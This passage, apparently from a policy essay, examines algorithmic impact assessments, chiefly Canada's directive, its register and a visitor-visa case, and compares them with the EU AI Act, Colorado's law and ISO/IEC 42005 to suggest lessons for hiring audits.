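From Level II upwards, outside experts review the system. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), they begin much as an auditor would, by comparing the department's answers with the available evidence and confirming the level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has addressed them.

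The department chooses the reviewers and may publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review. It must consider publishing a reply that lists the changes it will make or explains why it rejects a recommendation. Large platforms in the EU, by contrast, must reply to their auditors.

The review also misses the systems most likely to be rated at the wrong level. Level I systems need no review, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to reach Level I also avoids the experts who might have noticed the mistake. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a tool that helps process unemployment insurance claims, lists "None" under both peer review and notice. That rating may well be right. The Secretariat could find out how often Level I ratings are right by sending a random sample of the assessments to reviewers.

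### Do departments complete and publish them?

Departments were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that they had submitted only one assessment, which the Treasury Board itself had written. By April 2024 the public register had 18 entries, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reports that outside researchers had meanwhile listed 303 uses of AI by government agencies in Canada.

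The gap does not prove that hundreds of assessments were missing. A government spokesperson said the directive covers only uses of AI that directly affect individuals or businesses, and many, such as monitoring nature, do not. Researchers had the same difficulty interpreting New York's missing audits.

In November 2025 Canada published a broader register of its AI systems, which could eventually provide the missing denominator. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries. They came from 42 organisations, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems were for internal use, but an internal tool can affect outsiders if an officer uses it to sort their applications. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used, and few explained how staff learned to interpret its output.

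The register is an early version that officials assembled from existing documents, so some gaps may close. Das, Tessono and colleagues raise the more lasting objection that it offers "visibility without contestability". Readers can learn that a system exists, but the register gives them no way to dispute how a department uses it.

### Are the published answers accurate?

Nobody has systematically checked the published answers against the systems they describe. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from one case: the assessment of software that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. The software can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only officers can refuse an applicant, and they do not see the rules the software used.

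The immigration department's answers put the system at Level II, but the department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly on the grounds that the software only approves cases. That is a safeguard, but the software can still disadvantage the people it passes over if they wait longer or face closer scrutiny. The published answers give little detail about how the software sorts cases or how the sorting affects the outcome. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer, and many of the supporting documents, including those on bias testing, are not public.

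The expert review supplied some of the missing details. Canada's National Research Council identified the model as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules, and praised its transparency, but also recommended trying more complex models. The department replied that it preferred decision trees because they are easier to explain. Readers can judge both arguments, which they could not have done from the score alone.

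Das, Ahmed and colleagues then compared the documents with applicants' posts on Reddit. The applicants tried to work out from one another's experience how much money to show in their bank accounts, why officers had refused them and how long they would wait. One woman had applied for her parents to visit because she was pregnant and needed their help.

These posts are weak evidence about the software. Only about 5% of roughly 3,200 posts dealt with visitor visas, people with bad experiences may post more often, and applicants rarely knew whether software had handled their case. The posts are better evidence that the published assessment did not answer applicants' questions. It described how the government supervises the system, but applicants wanted to know what would happen to their applications.

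### Do assessors create the impacts they measure?

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper to *Assembling Accountability*, makes a deeper criticism. It argues that assessors help to construct the "impacts" they measure. An impact is what assessors, officials and companies agree to record, which can come to differ from the harm people suffer. An organisation may then reduce the recorded impact without reducing the harm.

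Canadian officials have to say how long a decision's effects will last and whether they are reversible. In the visa case, an official could reasonably call the refusal reversible because the pregnant applicant could apply again. That would be accurate, but the form has no place to record that a new visa issued after the birth would come too late to get her the help she needed.

A defender of assessments could reply that the same is true of every measure. The impact ratio also reduces unequal treatment to one number. Without any agreed measure, an organisation could ignore the harm, and a public measure at least lets critics show what it omits, as Das, Ahmed and colleagues did with visas. Metcalf and colleagues also want to keep assessments, but with the people who may suffer the harms helping to decide what counts as an impact.

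Under that remedy, if every department negotiated its own list of impacts with its own applicants, nobody could compare the results. A sensible compromise is to ask the same core questions about every system and let affected groups add others. An auditor could structure a rubric the same way, with legally required criteria and a published list of additions.

### Will firms bend the duty to their own ends?

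In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) argues that an assessment should make a firm think about harm while it can still change the design, and should produce a record that regulators can learn from. But firms interpret legal duties through their existing priorities, such as avoiding liability and shipping products on time. A question like "Could this tool harm disabled applicants?" may become "Has the legal department approved our answer?", and the firm can then complete every section of the assessment without changing the tool.

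Canada's scheme has a similar weakness, although it does not directly test this argument because it applies to public bodies. Research Money reported Fenwick McKelvey's criticism that a questionnaire is a limited evaluation tool and that the score leaves room for interpretation. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* likewise calls the Canadian version "checklist-style".

Selbst nevertheless supports assessments, because the second purpose can succeed even if the first fails. Even a self-serving record shows a regulator what firms test, what they consider reasonable and which risks they never mention, but it is only useful in this way if someone outside the firm sees it. Firms may write more cautiously if everything is published, so a regulator could receive the full assessment while the public gets the questions, the main answers and the reasons for any cuts.

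### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (Scott, 2025), a report for a Spanish consumer federation, lists among them public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a CV-ranking tool is not on the list, although the Act treats hiring tools as high-risk.

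Nobody has to complete the assessment yet. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but on 29 June the EU adopted a law postponing the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus* reports. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the law "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". But the delay also gives the European Commission time to finish the guidelines and template it has been preparing for the assessment. Without them, organisations might have produced documents that nobody could compare.

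Under Article 27, the organisation must report its results to the national authority that supervises AI products. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires public bodies to put a summary in an EU database. Private companies don't have to publish a summary, so a customer refused a loan may never see the lender's assessment.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, took a similar approach. Companies that used high-risk systems had to assess them every year and give the assessment to the state's attorney general on request, but did not have to publish it. People who received an unfavourable decision could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. They could not sue under the Act, because only the attorney general could enforce it. Lawmakers postponed the original start date of February 2026 before the Act took effect.

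ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, guides organisations in assessing an AI system's effects on people and society. It is voluntary and has no pass mark. It can help a company organise its work, but it gives outsiders no way to make the company publish or change anything.

Canada's directive is the most open of the four, but it is an internal rule that binds only the federal government. The Treasury Board can discipline a department that ignores it. An applicant can challenge an unfavourable decision, but neither the 2023 directive nor the 2024 draft provides a way to challenge the assessment itself.

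### What audits could borrow

The easiest rule to transfer is the requirement for a public register, which New York City lacks for its audits. Canada's experience shows that readers cannot tell from a register what is missing from it, so it would work best with signed exemption statements like those suggested for New York. These statements would extend AI Now's rule that agencies publish their definitions.

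Naming the assessor would also help readers. Canadian departments record the senior official responsible for a system, and reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest to the department. If an audit report named the people who signed it and listed their other work for the client, readers could compare one auditor's decisions across several companies. Named auditors would also have more to lose from a careless report, though naming them would not make them independent of the client.

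A fixed method would prevent clients from shopping for an easier rubric and make results comparable. But it would also spread any mistake in the rubric to every audit, as Canada's rule on unknown answers does for assessments. The authority in charge would have to revise the method from time to time. An earlier version of the Canadian tool had 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that officials have also changed how it calculates risk. Each audit report should therefore state which version the auditor used.

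Consultation would be most useful before the auditor sets the audit's scope. Disabled applicants might point out that a timed test penalises people who use screen readers, a problem that comparing results by race and sex would not reveal. The auditor should publish the concerns people raised and the reasons for leaving any out. Otherwise a client could count a meeting as consultation and ignore what was said. Applicants are less likely to notice a wrong formula or a missing data file, so consultation cannot replace technical checks.

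The right of challenge would change accountability most, because it gives affected people something to do with a public report. It could cover three different things:

- **The decision.** A rejected applicant asks a human to reconsider the case, which is the kind of recourse that Canada's directive provides.
- **The audit or assessment.** An applicants' group argues that the auditor misapplied a criterion or left out an important harm.
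- **The exemption.** Somebody argues that an organisation should have had its system audited and did not.

The first right can help one person without correcting the system. Suppose a tool advances 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. A rejected woman cannot see this disparity from her own case, because the tool also rejected half of the men. She needs either the published rates or an organisation that can collect many cases. Charities, unions and applicants' groups should therefore be able to bring the second and third kinds of challenge on other people's behalf.

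Under the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the law may complain to the national authority, which must take the complaint into account but does not have to give the complainant a ruling on whether a rights assessment was adequate. AI Now's proposal is stronger because it would let a court or oversight body stop an agency from using the system.

Outsiders could challenge a hiring audit under the same evidence rules as the client. A regulator would answer by a fixed date and could order a new test or a corrected report. The regulator could examine confidential evidence and publish its reasons without releasing the records. This system would cost money, but it would be less one-sided than one in which only the client can bring challenges.
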